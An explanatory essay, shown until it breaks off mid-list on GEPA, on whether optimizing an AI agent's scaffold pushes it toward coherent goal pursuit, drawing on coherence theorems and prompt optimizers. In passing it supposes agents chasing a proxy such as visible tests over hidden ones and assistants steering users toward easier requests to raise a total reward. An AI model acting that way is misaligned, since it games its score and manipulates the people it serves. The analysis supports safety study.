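# Does Optimizing a Whole AI Agent Scaffold Produce Coherent Goal Pursuit?

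## What an agent scaffold is, and why optimizing one might matter

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Most agents today consist of a language model and ordinary software around it. The language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it cannot open a file or run a command, and it keeps no record of earlier calls. The software around it, called the scaffold, adds these abilities. The scaffold includes the code that controls when the model is called, the prompts (the written instructions that go into each call), the tools and the memory.

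Many engineers call a scaffold a "harness." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand and "harness" for the software that then executes it. But as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, the running software keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool list, so the distinction is hard to maintain. "Scaffold" can therefore refer to both what the developer assembles and the software that runs it.

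A composite system is a model and its scaffold treated as a single thing that acts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and locates agency in the coupling of the two, not in the model alone. If that is right, studying only the model can miss goals that only the composite system has.

### The loop

The core of a scaffold is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, some facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The model only writes text, so when it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the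 prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool request.

The prompt grows with each call because it includes the history, and a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Details left out of that list can't influence later calls, so even a routine memory rule can affect what the agent does.

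An agent scaffold doesn't need much code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, includes a minimal scaffold of about 90 lines of Python, with a command-line tool and three tools for handling files. *Harness Engineering* conjectures, explicitly without proof, that a leading model in this scaffold would match the results of mini-SWE-agent, another minimal agent, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. It also conjectures that improving on those results depends mostly on better models. If so, optimizing the scaffold has limited room to help on that kind of task.

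### One run of a small coding agent

Larger scaffolds divide the work among modules, which are steps that each call a model with their own prompt. For example, a small coding agent could have a planner, a coder and a checker that all call the same model. A user might ask this agent for a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year.

The scaffold first calls the planner with the request and an instruction to break the job into steps. The planner returns a short plan: check whether the year divides by four, return 29 if it does and 28 if it doesn't, then try the function on two years. The control code saves the plan and pastes it into the coder's prompt. The coder then goes through the loop described above. It requests a new file, which the scaffold writes, and then a trial on 2023 and 2024, which the scaffold runs. Both answers are correct.

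The control code passes the request and the function to the checker, which is prompted to find inputs that break the function. The checker requests a test with 1900. The function returns 29, which is wrong because 1900 was not a leap year. The control code sends this error back to the coder, which adds an exception for every year ending in 00. The checker tests 1900 again, gets 28 and approves the function. The scaffold then returns the function to the user.

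Everything from the first call to the planner to the delivered function is one run. The function is still wrong, because it returns 28 for February 2000. That month had 29 days, since century years divisible by 400 are leap years.

### What an optimizer can change, and what it can score

An optimizer is a procedure that changes prompts, code or weights and keeps the changes that raise a score. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give a compact notation for what there is to change. They write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, and Σ for the scaffold. They then split the scaffold into four parts:

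Σ = (p, m, T, g)

In the coding agent, p is the three prompts. The memory rules m determine, for example, whether the coder's context still includes problems the checker reported earlier. T is the set of tools for files and commands. The control logic g includes the rule that sends a rejected function back to the coder, and perhaps another that stops the loop after five rounds. The agent's next action depends on θ, Σ and the temporary state of the current run.

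An optimizer can train the model's weights θ or edit its scaffold Σ, leaving the other unchanged. A model is frozen if its weights stay fixed while its scaffold changes.

Changing an agent's scaffold can improve its performance substantially even when the model stays fixed. *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) optimized the prompts of a planner, an executor and a validator on MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, without changing the model or the connections between the modules. The share of tasks for which the system's code passed every test rose from 5.54% to 41.89%, averaged over three repetitions. The starting score was very low, and much of the gain may have come from repairing bad instructions in the initial prompts, which another language model had written.

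A second, less rigorous comparison comes from a hand-built system. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requested an application for making video games twice, once from a single agent and once from a scaffold with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, using the same model both times. In the single agent's application, the game did not respond to input. The scaffold produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. Because this was one request judged by one person, it shows that a scaffold can make a large difference but provides little evidence of how often it does.

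The other choice is whether to score the output of one module or the result of the whole run (an end-to-end score). In the February example, the checker approved a faulty function, and anyone with a better set of tests could mark that verdict wrong without looking at the plan or the code. A grader could also read the plan alone and note that it leaves out the century rule. With an end-to-end score, the run gets zero if the tests include the year 2000.

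A score of zero doesn't show where the run went wrong. The planner left out a rule, the coder overcorrected, and the checker stopped after one century year. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which call or step was responsible. Zehle argues that optimizing such a system is fundamentally a credit assignment problem, because only the whole system is scored, while each prompt governs only one part of it. If the coder introduces a bug, the planner and the checker shouldn't receive the same penalty as the coder.

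Anthropic's engineer used both kinds of score, by hand. To improve the evaluator, the engineer judged that module on its own, reading its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its prompt over several rounds. Later, to simplify the scaffold, the engineer removed one component at a time and looked at what happened to the final application. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it, and dropped a rule that divided the work into short stages because a newer model could manage without it. This was a very mild form of selection on the end-to-end result, since one person made a handful of decisions. Automated optimizers make the same sort of decision without anyone reading the logs.

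### The worry about systems shaped as wholes

Much of the fear of dangerous goal pursuit in AI concerns systems that have been strongly optimized as a whole. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay that compares judging an AI system's steps with judging its results, uses the game-playing system MuZero to show how this affects a system's parts. MuZero's three networks are trained together, for reward and for consistency with one another. One of them maps a state and an action to the next state, as a model of the world would, but it only has to be useful to the other two, so it need not represent the game in a way that a person could recognize.

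A hand-written scaffold looks much safer by this standard. A person chose each module's job and described it in readable words, and no optimizer has pushed the modules to work together toward some further goal. Ought doubted that such arrangements would stay that way. A developer can start with a sensible division of labour, then adjust the parts to raise one overall metric, and soon nobody can interpret the parts in isolation. Ought predicted strong pressure to optimize most digital systems this way.

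Selection can also happen without any optimizing software. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an early essay on the risks of these systems, argued that programmers would copy and extend whichever open-source scaffolds worked best. If "best" means carrying out an instruction such as "make me as much money as possible", this process favours systems that choose actions purely for their results. The essay calls this argument speculative, and it was written about programmers sharing code by hand. Optimizers now copy and edit the loop's prompts and control code automatically.

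### Coherence and goal-directedness

People expect strong optimization to produce coherence, which means choosing as if by one consistent ranking of outcomes, so that no choice wastes what another gained. The standard example of incoherence is the money pump. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free switch from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. She is again due a slice of mushroom, but has one penny less.

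Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have saved her the penny. There are six such rankings, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. Coherence constrains how preferences fit together but doesn't determine what they should be.

If she knows all the offers in advance, she can avoid the simple version by working backwards from the last offer and stopping in time. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical treatment of the subject, accepts this but rearranges the offers so that she pays even with foresight. Suppose she holds a mushroom slice and hears the whole schedule beforehand. First she can pay a penny to keep her slice and end the dealing. If she declines, she can switch to onion and end it there. If she declines that too, she can switch to pineapple. She would accept the last offer because she prefers pineapple to mushroom. The second offer is therefore a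 choice between onion and pineapple, and she would take onion. That makes the first offer a choice between onion and mushroom minus a penny. If she prefers mushroom by more than a penny's worth, she pays to keep a slice she already had.

Mathematical results known as coherence theorems extend the lesson to choices under uncertainty, though *There are no coherence theorems* disputes how people use them.

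A composite system can also have circular preferences, even if none of its modules does. Suppose a coding agent has three working versions of a function: a short one, a fast one, and a guarded one that checks its input for errors. The planner is prompted to favor simplicity, so it replaces the fast version with the short one. The checker is prompted to favor safety, so it replaces the short version with the guarded one. The coder is prompted to favor speed, so it replaces the guarded version with the fast one. Unless something stops the loop, it repeats indefinitely, and the user pays for a model call at every step.

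Goal-directedness is a separate idea, the degree to which steering toward some outcome explains what a system does across varied situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests for it by rearranging a grid world without making the task harder and checking whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a narrower definition, a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This distinguishes an agent that doesn't try from one that tries and fails. They also explain that safety researchers care about goal-directedness because too much of it is a prerequisite for an AI that uses unethical or unsafe means toward a longer-term goal.

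### Two possible answers

On one view, optimizing a scaffold restores the pressure toward coherence that hand assembly left out. The circling coding agent wastes model calls and may never finish. An optimizer that scores whole runs, with a limit on time or cost, will discard variants that circle and keep variants whose modules work toward the same goal. This is selection pressure, in that the optimizer keeps a property because it raises the score. With enough selection pressure and varied enough tasks, the three modules might come to act as one agent with one set of priorities, even if nobody wrote those priorities down.

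The other answer is that the optimization is too local, too weak or too narrow for that. If an optimizer rewrites only the checker's prompt and scores only the bugs that the checker finds, its score doesn't measure the circling. An optimizer that scores whole runs may find a simple patch, such as a rule in the control code that stops after two rounds, which raises the score but leaves the three prompts in conflict. Even an optimizer that reconciles the prompts for small programming tasks has selected for consistent choices among small programs, which may have no bearing on how the agent behaves elsewhere.

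If the first answer is right, an optimized scaffold should also choose more consistently on tasks that the optimizer never scored. If the second is right, the improvement should shrink or vanish on those tasks, and inspecting the scaffold should reveal patches like the two-round rule.

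## Formal arguments: when selection on a score favours coherence

Coherence arguments are generalizations of the money pump. Their premise is that anyone whose choices fit no consistent ranking will, in some situation, give up something they value for nothing, so highly successful agents will make choices that fit one. The usual standard for whether choices fit a ranking comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

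The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. For a coding agent, the outcomes might be a correct function, a faulty function and no function, and asking the coder for one more revision is a lottery over the three. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
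2. Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any probability p above 0 and below 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides doesn't change the choice.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse. An agent that ranks a correct function above none, and none above a faulty one, will accept a small enough risk of the faulty one.

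An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. Such an agent is called an expected utility maximizer. The theorem doesn't involve losing money, but separate money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent that violates an axiom exposes itself to a sure loss.

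### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The best-known objection is that the conclusion is empty. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes an arbitrary policy and builds a utility function for it. Let h be the history of the world so far and a an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects the full point at every step, so it maximizes U. A robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" are both expected utility maximizers in this sense. Neither steers toward anything, and there is no particular way to exploit them. If every behaviour counts as coherent, an AI's coherence is not evidence that it is goal-directed.

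The construction works because it treats whole histories as outcomes. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are places, she has spent $150 to end up where she started, but if outcomes are journeys, she may have wanted a round trip. No coherence theorem requires her to care about places, and some sensible goals do concern histories. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at a single moment would not show whether she succeeded. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence that the essay compares, but not in its broad conclusion that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour.

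Much of this difficulty goes away when someone optimizes a scaffold, because the score determines what counts as an outcome. Suppose an optimizer records only whether the final function passed its tests and how much the run cost. Two runs that match on both then count as the same outcome, whatever the agent did along the way. The optimizer will discard an agent that cycles through the same versions of a function in favour of a cheaper one that passes the same tests, even though the first agent could be described as maximizing a preference for cycling.

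Shah claimed only that intelligence by itself doesn't imply goals, and that any stronger conclusion needs empirical facts about humans or about the processes that build agents. A scaffold optimizer is one of those processes.

### Pressure on the process that makes the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but rejects what people infer from it. Coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more likely than others, even if it rules none out.

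Grace also argues that looking coherent from outside isn't enough. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could make sense of these choices by supposing that the assistant enjoys saying yes to salespeople. But if its internal mechanism weighs money against gym access at a different rate in each comparison, the assistant is wasting money by its own standards, and changing that mechanism would save some.

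She lists three routes by which such waste could lead to change. An incoherent agent may reform itself, the process that produces the agent (deliberate design or selection for success) may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Scaffold optimization is an example of the second route. The agent does not need to recognize its own inconsistencies, because the optimizer runs many variants and compares their scores.

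Grace doesn't work out this route. She concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two routes to be similar, but admits that she hasn't thought them through. One of her footnotes shows how the routes differ. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. But you and the AI together have done worse than you could have, so you have a reason to change it. Outside pressure pushes the agent toward consistency with its maker's standard, which for an automated optimizer is the score.

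*Agency and Coherence* describes how selection could produce coherence without any reflection. It imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators go in circles, and others take wasteful detours. A few have reflexes that happen never to undo each other. These replicators more often reach situations that help them reproduce, so their reflexes spread. The essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of coherence arguments, on an agent that trades five apples on Monday for something it exchanges for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. An outer optimizer that trains the agent out of this makes its separate habits fit together, even though no mechanism inside the agent checks that they do. An optimizer might plausibly do the same to modules with separate prompts.

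*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the general form of the idea. A selection theorem describes what kinds of agent an outer process, such as evolution, machine learning or a market, will tend to select across a broad class of environments. One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion. Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet 60% of the time and can stake any share of her wealth each round. Staking everything maximizes her expected wealth but leaves her only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten rounds. In the long run, gamblers who stake 20% almost surely end up richest, because that share maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. A process that selects for wealth would therefore end up selecting gamblers who act as if they valued the logarithm of wealth, even if they had no concept of a logarithm.

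Coherence theorems fit this programme less neatly because, as Wentworth observes, they don't directly involve selection. They show that some better strategy exists, and we then expect selection to find it, all else equal. For a scaffold, this expectation assumes that the optimizer can write the better variant and that its search will find it.

Grace thinks more coherence tends to mean more goal-directedness, because conflict wastes effort. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving will cover less ground in any direction than either would alone. She expects a system that sheds such conflicts to behave much as it did before, with less waste, and thinks it unlikely to end up as something like Shah's twitching robot. But she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans remain incoherent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands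 of years of biological and cultural evolution.

### A theorem with three final states

The clearest formal case for pressure towards coherence is Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which involves no trades, adversaries or money. Its agent moves from state to state, and the current state and chosen action fully determine the next state. Only the final state has value.

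A version with three states shows how the proof works. Call the states A, B and C, suppose that the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, and suppose that it always stays where it is. Let V be the value of each state at the end. An agent that starts in A finishes in A, although it could have finished in B or C. That is optimal only if

V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(A) ≥ V(C).

An agent that starts in B finishes in B, which is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(B) ≥ V(C). Starting in C gives V(C) ≥ V(A) and V(C) ≥ V(B). All six inequalities hold together only if

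V(A) = V(B) = V(C).

So staying put is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. By contrast, a policy that stays in A or B but moves from C to A is optimal if A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth 0, so the agent could be aiming to end up in A or B. In general, the policies that are optimal only when all final states are equally valuable are exactly those whose choices contradict each other, directly or through a chain, across all the final states.

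The same calculation applies to the coding agent that cycles between a fast, a short and a guarded version of a function. If the agent could have written any of the three at every step, each replacement is optimal only if the new version is worth at least as much as the other two. The whole cycle is therefore optimal only if all three are equally valuable. If the user needs the fast version, the agent delivers it only if the loop happens to stop on that version.

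The result depends on the rule that intermediate steps earn no reward. If the agent gets enough reward for each step on which it stays put, staying put becomes optimal whatever the final states are worth. A developer could produce the same effect in the coding agent by scoring the planner on how often it shortens the code, the checker on how many guards it adds and the coder on how often it speeds the code up. The circling agent would then score highly. Training methods that reward individual steps can have this effect, depending on what they reward.

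Wentworth and Lorell consider this the proper answer to Shah's construction. Coherence is always relative to something in particular, and it is a substantive property when an agent makes choices now for the sake of a much later result. An end-to-end score on a long run is a good example of such a result.

The theorem is a toy result mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. The proof fails if the agent can't observe its current state, and a coding agent usually doesn't know whether its function is correct. The requirement of exact optimality is less of a problem. If a policy only has to come within a small amount of the best achievable value, contradictory choices imply that the final values are close together instead of equal. Selection that allows small losses will therefore also allow small conflicts between choices.

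### Rewards that depend on more than outcomes

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, uses the same dependence on outcomes to argue that training could produce an absolutist agent that coherence pressure would not change. An absolutist agent refuses certain acts, such as killing, no matter how much good they would do, although it may take small risks of committing them.

Such an agent can't be an expected utility maximizer. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who points a revolver at Amber and knows that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing kills Amber and holding fire leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in line, firing only frightens her. Ronnie must not kill to save others, but he may take a 1% risk of killing. He should hold fire if he knows that the chamber in line is loaded, and also if he knows that it is empty, since there would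 be nobody to save. Because he doesn't know which it is, he should fire. His preference is the same in both cases but reverses when he is unsure which one he is in, which violates independence.

According to one coherence argument, training will remove this pattern because it sometimes leaves the agent with less value. Barrington replies that this assumes training rewards only outcomes. For example, a system might prescribe a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the system when the patient recovers and punishes it heavily when the patient dies. Barrington would punish it for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers. With that reward, the absolutist policy earns the most, so selection would not remove it.

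His other design has two modules that closely resemble a planner and a checker. A maximizer proposes actions, and a separately trained vetoer blocks any that are too risky. Blocked proposals receive no reward, so the maximizer learns to stop making them.

This seems right as long as the vetoer is trained only to judge risk, but it doesn't apply to a scaffold in which one optimizer rewrites both modules to raise one outcome score. Vetoing an action that would have raised the score then counts against a variant, so variants with a more lenient vetoer will tend to be selected. Even if nobody edits the vetoer, the maximizer still has an incentive to find harmful proposals that the vetoer fails to recognize as harmful. Barrington accepts that an absolutist system would look for loopholes in its duties, and concludes that developers would have to specify the duties precisely.

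### Incomplete preferences

Critics of coherence arguments most often attack the completeness axiom. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, in which case any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Or it may have a gap in its preferences, so that it still prefers neither after a small improvement. For example, someone undecided between two careers often remains undecided when one of them offers an extra dollar a year.

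Preferential gaps can cause losses. Suppose a coding agent has a short, tidy version of a function and could also have a guarded version, or an untidy version that is the short one with some useless lines left in. The agent prefers the tidy version to the untidy one but has a preferential gap between each of those and the guarded version. It might swap the tidy version for the guarded one, then the guarded one for the untidy one. It would end up with a worse version than it started with, even though it disliked neither swap.

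The agent doesn't have to make both swaps, though. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule, proposed by Elliott Thornley, under which the agent never accepts an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the tidy version, it therefore declines the untidy one. Petersen then formalized a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The paper concludes that rational agents don't have to be expected utility maximizers.

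Defenders of coherence arguments can still rely on a weaker result. An agent with circular preferences is open to a money pump whether or not the rest of its preferences are complete. The circling coding agent has circular preferences, so it is incoherent even by this weaker standard.

An optimizer can remove only what lowers the score. An agent with gaps in its preferences and a good rule for handling them avoids the same losses as an expected utility maximizer, so a score that reflects only those losses can't distinguish the two. In a scaffold, following that rule requires the agent to remember which options it turned down, and a memory rule that shortens the history may delete that information. An optimizer could repair the resulting losses by keeping a list of rejected options, which would leave the agent's preferences as incomplete as before, or by writing a complete ranking into the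 prompts.

### A committee or a single agent

A group of modules can have incomplete preferences even when each module's own preferences are complete. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth says he had earlier argued that coherence, properly applied to systems with internal state, yields a committee, which has several utility functions instead of one. A committee avoids any choice that leaves some member worse off and none better off. He got the idea after trying and failing to apply coherence theorems to financial markets.

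Suppose the planner favours short code, the checker favours guarded code, and the control code allows a change only if neither rejects it. The system then keeps whichever version it starts with. This is the stay-put policy from the toy theorem, so the only single set of values it is optimal for is the trivial one. But nobody can money-pump the system, because the planner or the checker would reject the trade that left it worse off by its own standard.

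Wentworth and Lorell have since argued that such committees tend to merge, because their members can gain by trading. Say that half of the tasks are throwaway scripts that start out guarded, and half are payment systems that start out short. Shortening a script is worth 4 to the planner and costs the checker 1. Guarding a payment system is worth 4 to the checker and costs the planner 1. With vetoes, neither change happens and both modules gain nothing. If they agree in advance to allow both changes, each can expect

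½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5

per task. After the agreement, the system chooses as if it were maximizing the sum of the two modules' values. In more complicated cases the members may need to agree on a lottery, but the direction is the same, toward one utility function.

The merger may be only partial, since an agreement about scripts and payment systems leaves every other disagreement in place. Petersen's results also suggest that an agent can plan ahead well enough to get gains like these while some of its preferences remain incomplete.

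Modules in a scaffold usually can't negotiate unless the control code gives them a way to. An optimizer can produce the same result as negotiation by trying a prompt that tells the checker to leave scripts alone and keeping it if the score rises. But the optimizer doesn't need the checker's agreement, so it would keep a change that serves only the planner's priorities if that scored best. The usual reason for expecting a fair compromise between the modules' original priorities therefore doesn't apply, and the merged system will lean toward whatever the score measures.

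### Bounded services and long tasks

Eric Drexler has argued for a picture of advanced AI as many services rather than a single unified agent. Ngo notes that these services use limited time and resources. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Drexler's work suggests that economic incentives could favour such services over agents. They make a similar case for tools, which can be coherent within one task without having preferences about anything outside it. A route planner or a theorem prover, for example, does a limited amount of computation and stops. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it plausible that people could build economically transformative AI by combining such tools.

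A scaffold resembles this kind of combination in that each module receives a prompt, returns some text and stops. But these limits on each module don't limit what an optimizer selects for. If it scores whole runs, it can favour a planner whose plans are useful only because of how the checker will treat them.

There is a related problem one level up, between tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system with a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state s and on a context c, such as the user's current instruction. If the system maximizes the total

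U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T),

it has an incentive to bring about contexts that pay well, for instance by persuading the user to ask for easier things. Selection on a total score could favour the same behaviour, provided that a variant can influence which tasks it gets. An optimizer that runs every variant on the same fixed list of separate tasks removes that opportunity. One that scores an assistant over months of conversation with the same user does not.

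An argument that circulates on AI safety forums challenges the services view by holding that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds. A long task takes many actions, often in several different areas, and a system that keeps changing its aim will never finish it. Whatever finishes the task must therefore have directed all those actions toward the same result, whether or not anyone would call it an agent.

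The standard reply is that a coherent process doesn't need a coherent mind inside it. This reply is strong for scaffolds, because a saved plan, a set of tests and a stopping rule can keep a long run directed at one goal even if the model behind each call has no lasting aim. Composite systems could then become much more coherent without any change in their models. The argument from tasks also implies little pressure towards coherence when tasks are short, because a request for one small function may be finished before any conflict between modules matters.

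### A planner and a checker with one budget

An invented example helps show when the pressure exists. A coding agent has a fixed budget for each task, and its score is the percentage of tasks on which the final function passes a set of hidden tests. The last dollar the planner spends on drafting alternative plans adds 2 percentage points to the score. The checker is prompted to avoid expensive tests, so it does not spend one more dollar that would add 5 percentage points.

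Each module may be perfectly consistent by itself. Together they buy accuracy at 2 points per dollar and turn it down at 5, and no single exchange rate between money and accuracy fits both choices. Moving one dollar from the planner to the checker loses 2 points and gains 5:

−2 + 5 = +3 points, at the same total cost.

An optimizer that holds the budget fixed will keep a variant that makes this move, if it finds one. Further moves will usually gain less, because each additional dollar of testing tends to catch fewer new bugs. If P(x) is the number of points that x dollars of planning add, C(y) is the number that y dollars of checking add, and the two simply sum, then the best division of a budget B (with some money going to each) satisfies

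P′(x) = C′(y), with x + y = B.

The last dollar buys the same amount of accuracy on both sides. In this example, that equality is all that coherence amounts to.

If the score ignores cost, the optimizer can give the checker an extra dollar and leave the planner's budget unchanged, for a gain of 5 points instead of 3. The planner still spends money at a return of 2 points per dollar, and a variant that also spent at a return of 0.2 would score slightly higher. Selection therefore favours more spending wherever it helps, but it doesn't push the modules to trade money for accuracy at the same rate.

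A score can also subtract points for spending, say 3 per dollar. Cutting the planner's last dollar then saves 3 points and loses 2, for a gain of 1. Giving the checker another dollar adds 5 points and subtracts 3, for a gain of 2. The total gain is again 3 points, but the optimizer can find each improvement separately, without comparing the two modules. Their spending still becomes consistent, because the same penalty applies to each dollar either module spends.

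The modules themselves don't have to change for this to happen. Control code that limits how much of the budget goes to plans and reserves the rest for tests gains the same 3 points, even though the checker's prompt still instructs it to be sparing.

### Four conditions for the pressure

Changing one feature of the example at a time shows what the pressure depends on:

1. The score must depend on the outcome of whole runs, including whatever the conflict wastes. If a developer grades the planner on the quality of its plans and the checker on its thrift, both get good grades and nobody notices the missing 3 points. A score that leaves out cost has the same blind spot.
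2. The optimizer must be able to change the parts in conflict, or the code that connects them. If it can edit only the coder's prompt, the dollar stays with the planner. Barrington's vetoer survives for this reason, as long as it remains outside the optimizer's reach.
3. The tasks must contain trade-offs on which the conflict costs score. If the first plan works on every task and one quick test catches every bug, both modules can hold on to their exchange rates forever. Gaps in preferences can persist in the same way.
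4. The search must propose a better variant and detect that it is better. With a pass rate near 50%, a trial on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two independent trials has one of about 7. A gain of 3 points would be lost in the noise. Getting that standard error down to 1.5 points takes about 2,200 tasks per variant, or fewer if both variants attempt the same tasks.

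Meeting all four still doesn't guarantee a coherent system, because coherence itself takes time and computation. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never slips but takes 1 unit of time per step with one that slips on 1% of steps and takes 0.99 units. If a single slip loses the race, the faster agent is still more likely than not to win any race of up to 68 steps, since 0.99⁶⁸ is just over one half. A scaffold that makes an extra model call to reconcile its modules is similarly slowed on every task, and on short tasks a sloppier one may score higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic problem that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical amount of computation is enough to choose in full accordance with the axioms, so even a very capable system may do better with approximations.

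### Being selected by a score and pursuing it

Suppose the optimizer has fixed the budget conflict by adding a rule to the control code: draft one plan, then run two rounds of tests. The rule is there because it raised the score, but the finished agent can follow it without referring to the score, so selecting the agent by its score doesn't make the agent pursue that score. Similarly, the gambler who stakes 20% may have no idea why her strategy works.

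The two agents behave differently when circumstances change. If tests become ten times as expensive, a dollar of testing that used to add 5 points adds only half a point, and planning, at 2 points per dollar, becomes the better buy. An agent with the fixed rule keeps running two rounds of tests. An agent that pursues the score and knows the new prices moves its money back to planning without any further optimization. If goal-directedness means steering toward an outcome across varied situations, only the agent that adjusts is goal-directed with respect to the score.

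Selection can still produce goal pursuit. If prices vary a lot from task to task, no fixed rule will do well, and the best prompt the optimizer finds may simply tell every module to pass as many hidden tests as possible for the money. A capable model might then work out how to do that on each new task. Despite his objection, Shah expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. The agent could also pursue a proxy for the score, such as passing the tests it can see, if the two rose and fell together on every task the optimizer used.

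The two kinds of agent need different precautions. A developer can inspect a fixed rule and see roughly what it will do, including where it will waste money. An agent that pursues the score can come up with methods that never appeared during the search, so a developer won't find all of them by inspecting the variants the optimizer kept.

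## Prompt and program optimizers: what they change and what they score

The simplest automated optimizers for scaffolds change only text. They start from a program with several modules, leave its control code and its models alone, and search for prompts that raise its score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write the problem in a general form that also allows changes to the weights, which some methods combine with changes to the prompts. If the models are frozen, the goal is to find the prompts Π that maximize

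E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ].

Here Φ is the program, Π is its list of prompts (one for each module), and Θ is the fixed weights. A task consists of an input x and grading information m, such as the correct answer or a set of tests. The metric μ scores the program's final output from 0 to 1, and E is the average over tasks.

This is an end-to-end score because μ doesn't evaluate the text that modules pass to each other. Common choices of μ, such as an exact match with the correct answer or the share of tests passed, don't measure resource use, so wasted calls don't lower the score.

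### From saved examples to written criticism

Khattab and colleagues built DSPy, a programming framework that treats the instructions and examples in each module's prompt as adjustable parts of the program. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes how DSPy's early optimizers chose examples. The optimizer runs the program on training tasks and records each module's input and output. If the final output scores above a threshold, the optimizer treats every step as correct and saves each one as a possible example for that module's prompt. It then tries random sets of these examples and keeps the best set.

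This assigns credit imprecisely. If the tests for the February function covered only 2023 and 2024, a run could pass with a plan that ignores century years, and the optimizer would save that plan as a good example for the planner.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' MIPRO also searches over written instructions. A language model reads a summary of the data and the program, then proposes several instructions for each module. A separate search then looks for a combination that works. MIPRO beat simpler optimizers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13 percentage points.

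Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflective Context Learning* that TextGrad treats the program as a graph and passes written criticism back through its modules, much as training a neural network passes gradients back through its layers. They also compare their own method to gradient descent, but warn that written feedback can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a real gradient can't.

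### GEPA step by step

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines written criticism with an evolutionary search. It keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a full set of prompts for the program. At first the pool contains only the original prompts. The optimizer then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool and one module of that candidate. The modules take turns.
2. It runs the program on three training tasks and records the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the score and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
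3. A language model reads the module's current prompt and this record, and writes a new prompt for the module.
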